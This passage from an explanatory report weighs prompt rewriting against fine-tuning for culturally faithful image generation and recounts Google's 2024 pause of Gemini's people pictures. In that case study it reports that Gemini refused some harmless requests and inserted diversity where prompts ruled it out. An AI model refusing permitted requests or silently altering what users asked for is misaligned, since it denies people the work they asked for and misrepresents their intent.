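Training can also fail because the rewriter changes the style of the prompt. MultiMaxPO's gain in balance shrank by more than half when the test prompts opened with different words from the training prompts. A rewriter that turns three words into a paragraph changes the prompt far more. Developers can reduce this risk by training on rewritten prompts and by testing the whole system as users encounter it.

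The same clichés could enter the training data. Malakouti and colleagues trained their cultural vectors on pictures from three commercial generators, and the commercial systems in their benchmark include DALL-E 3, which rewrites prompts automatically. Some of the exaggeration in the fine-tuned model may therefore come from words that a rewriter added, but they did not examine this possibility.

Since the rewriter is usually a language model, developers can also train it. Shekhawat and colleagues trained one to increase visual variety, and the same method could in principle use a reward for cultural faithfulness instead. But a rewriter trained on a poor measure of cultural faithfulness would pass that measure's errors to every generator that used it.

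### Google's withdrawal of Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini added variety to prompts that did not allow for it. According to Fortune (2024), it depicted figures from colonial history and the pope as people of colour. Users also obtained images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature.

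The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that users who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may want to see a range of people. Google had therefore tuned the feature to provide one, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. He added that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or for people in a particular historical setting should produce what the user asked for.

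Raghavan did not say whether "tuning" meant training the model or rewriting prompts. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributed the failures to prompt rewriting. A report in the AI Incident Database notes that OpenAI secretly began adding words such as "Black" and "female" to prompts in July 2022, and that Gemini seemed to do something similar. Prompt rewriting is a plausible explanation, but Google's statement does not confirm it.

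Whichever method Google used, equal or proportional shares make sense only for characteristics that the prompt leaves open. KG-FairDiff's rule of keeping any characteristic the user names would work for "a Black teacher" but not for "a German soldier in 1943", which names no ethnicity and requires historical knowledge to rewrite accurately. Removing the instruction to vary people isn't a complete solution either. In an example from Brookings, a system expanded a request for rich people into a description of a luxurious ballroom without mentioning diversity, and the resulting picture showed little ethnic variety.

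Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were unacceptable and promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing (Michigan Public, 2024). Pictures of people began to return in August 2024 with a new generator, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and tests in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. Gemini still would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors. The announcement did not explain how the system now decides when to vary the people it shows. The WORLDVIEW audit found that Google was still rewriting prompts for Imagen 4 in March 2026.

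### Cost, control and missing knowledge

Rewriting prompts takes less computation than training at first, but the work recurs with new prompts. Culture-TRIP can make around fifteen calls to a 70-billion-weight language model for one prompt, although a developer could save the description of a *hangari* and reuse it. Malakouti and colleagues trained once per country, on a single graphics processor, and generating each picture then took no more computation than before. Training therefore becomes more attractive as the number of pictures grows. However, rewriting also works with commercial generators whose weights are not public.

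Changing the prompt also gives users more control, if they can see the new prompt. They can delete an unwanted detail, such as a koala, whereas a change spread across millions of weights is much harder to inspect. Training may still be necessary when a generator keeps drawing a man after the user has asked for a woman.

The two approaches can also work together. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with survey questions, adding a country's real answers to the prompt helped slightly more than fine-tuning, and doing both helped most. The fine-tuning used only the model's own answers, so training on new information might have helped more.

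For images, the choice between changing the prompt and fine-tuning depends largely on whether a description can make up for what the generator hasn't learned. A description is often enough for a jar, because therest of the training images include its shape, colour and material. It is less help with the Museum of Islamic Art in Doha, because even a detailed description would fit many other buildings. In that case the generator needs pictures, which can be supplied through fine-tuning.
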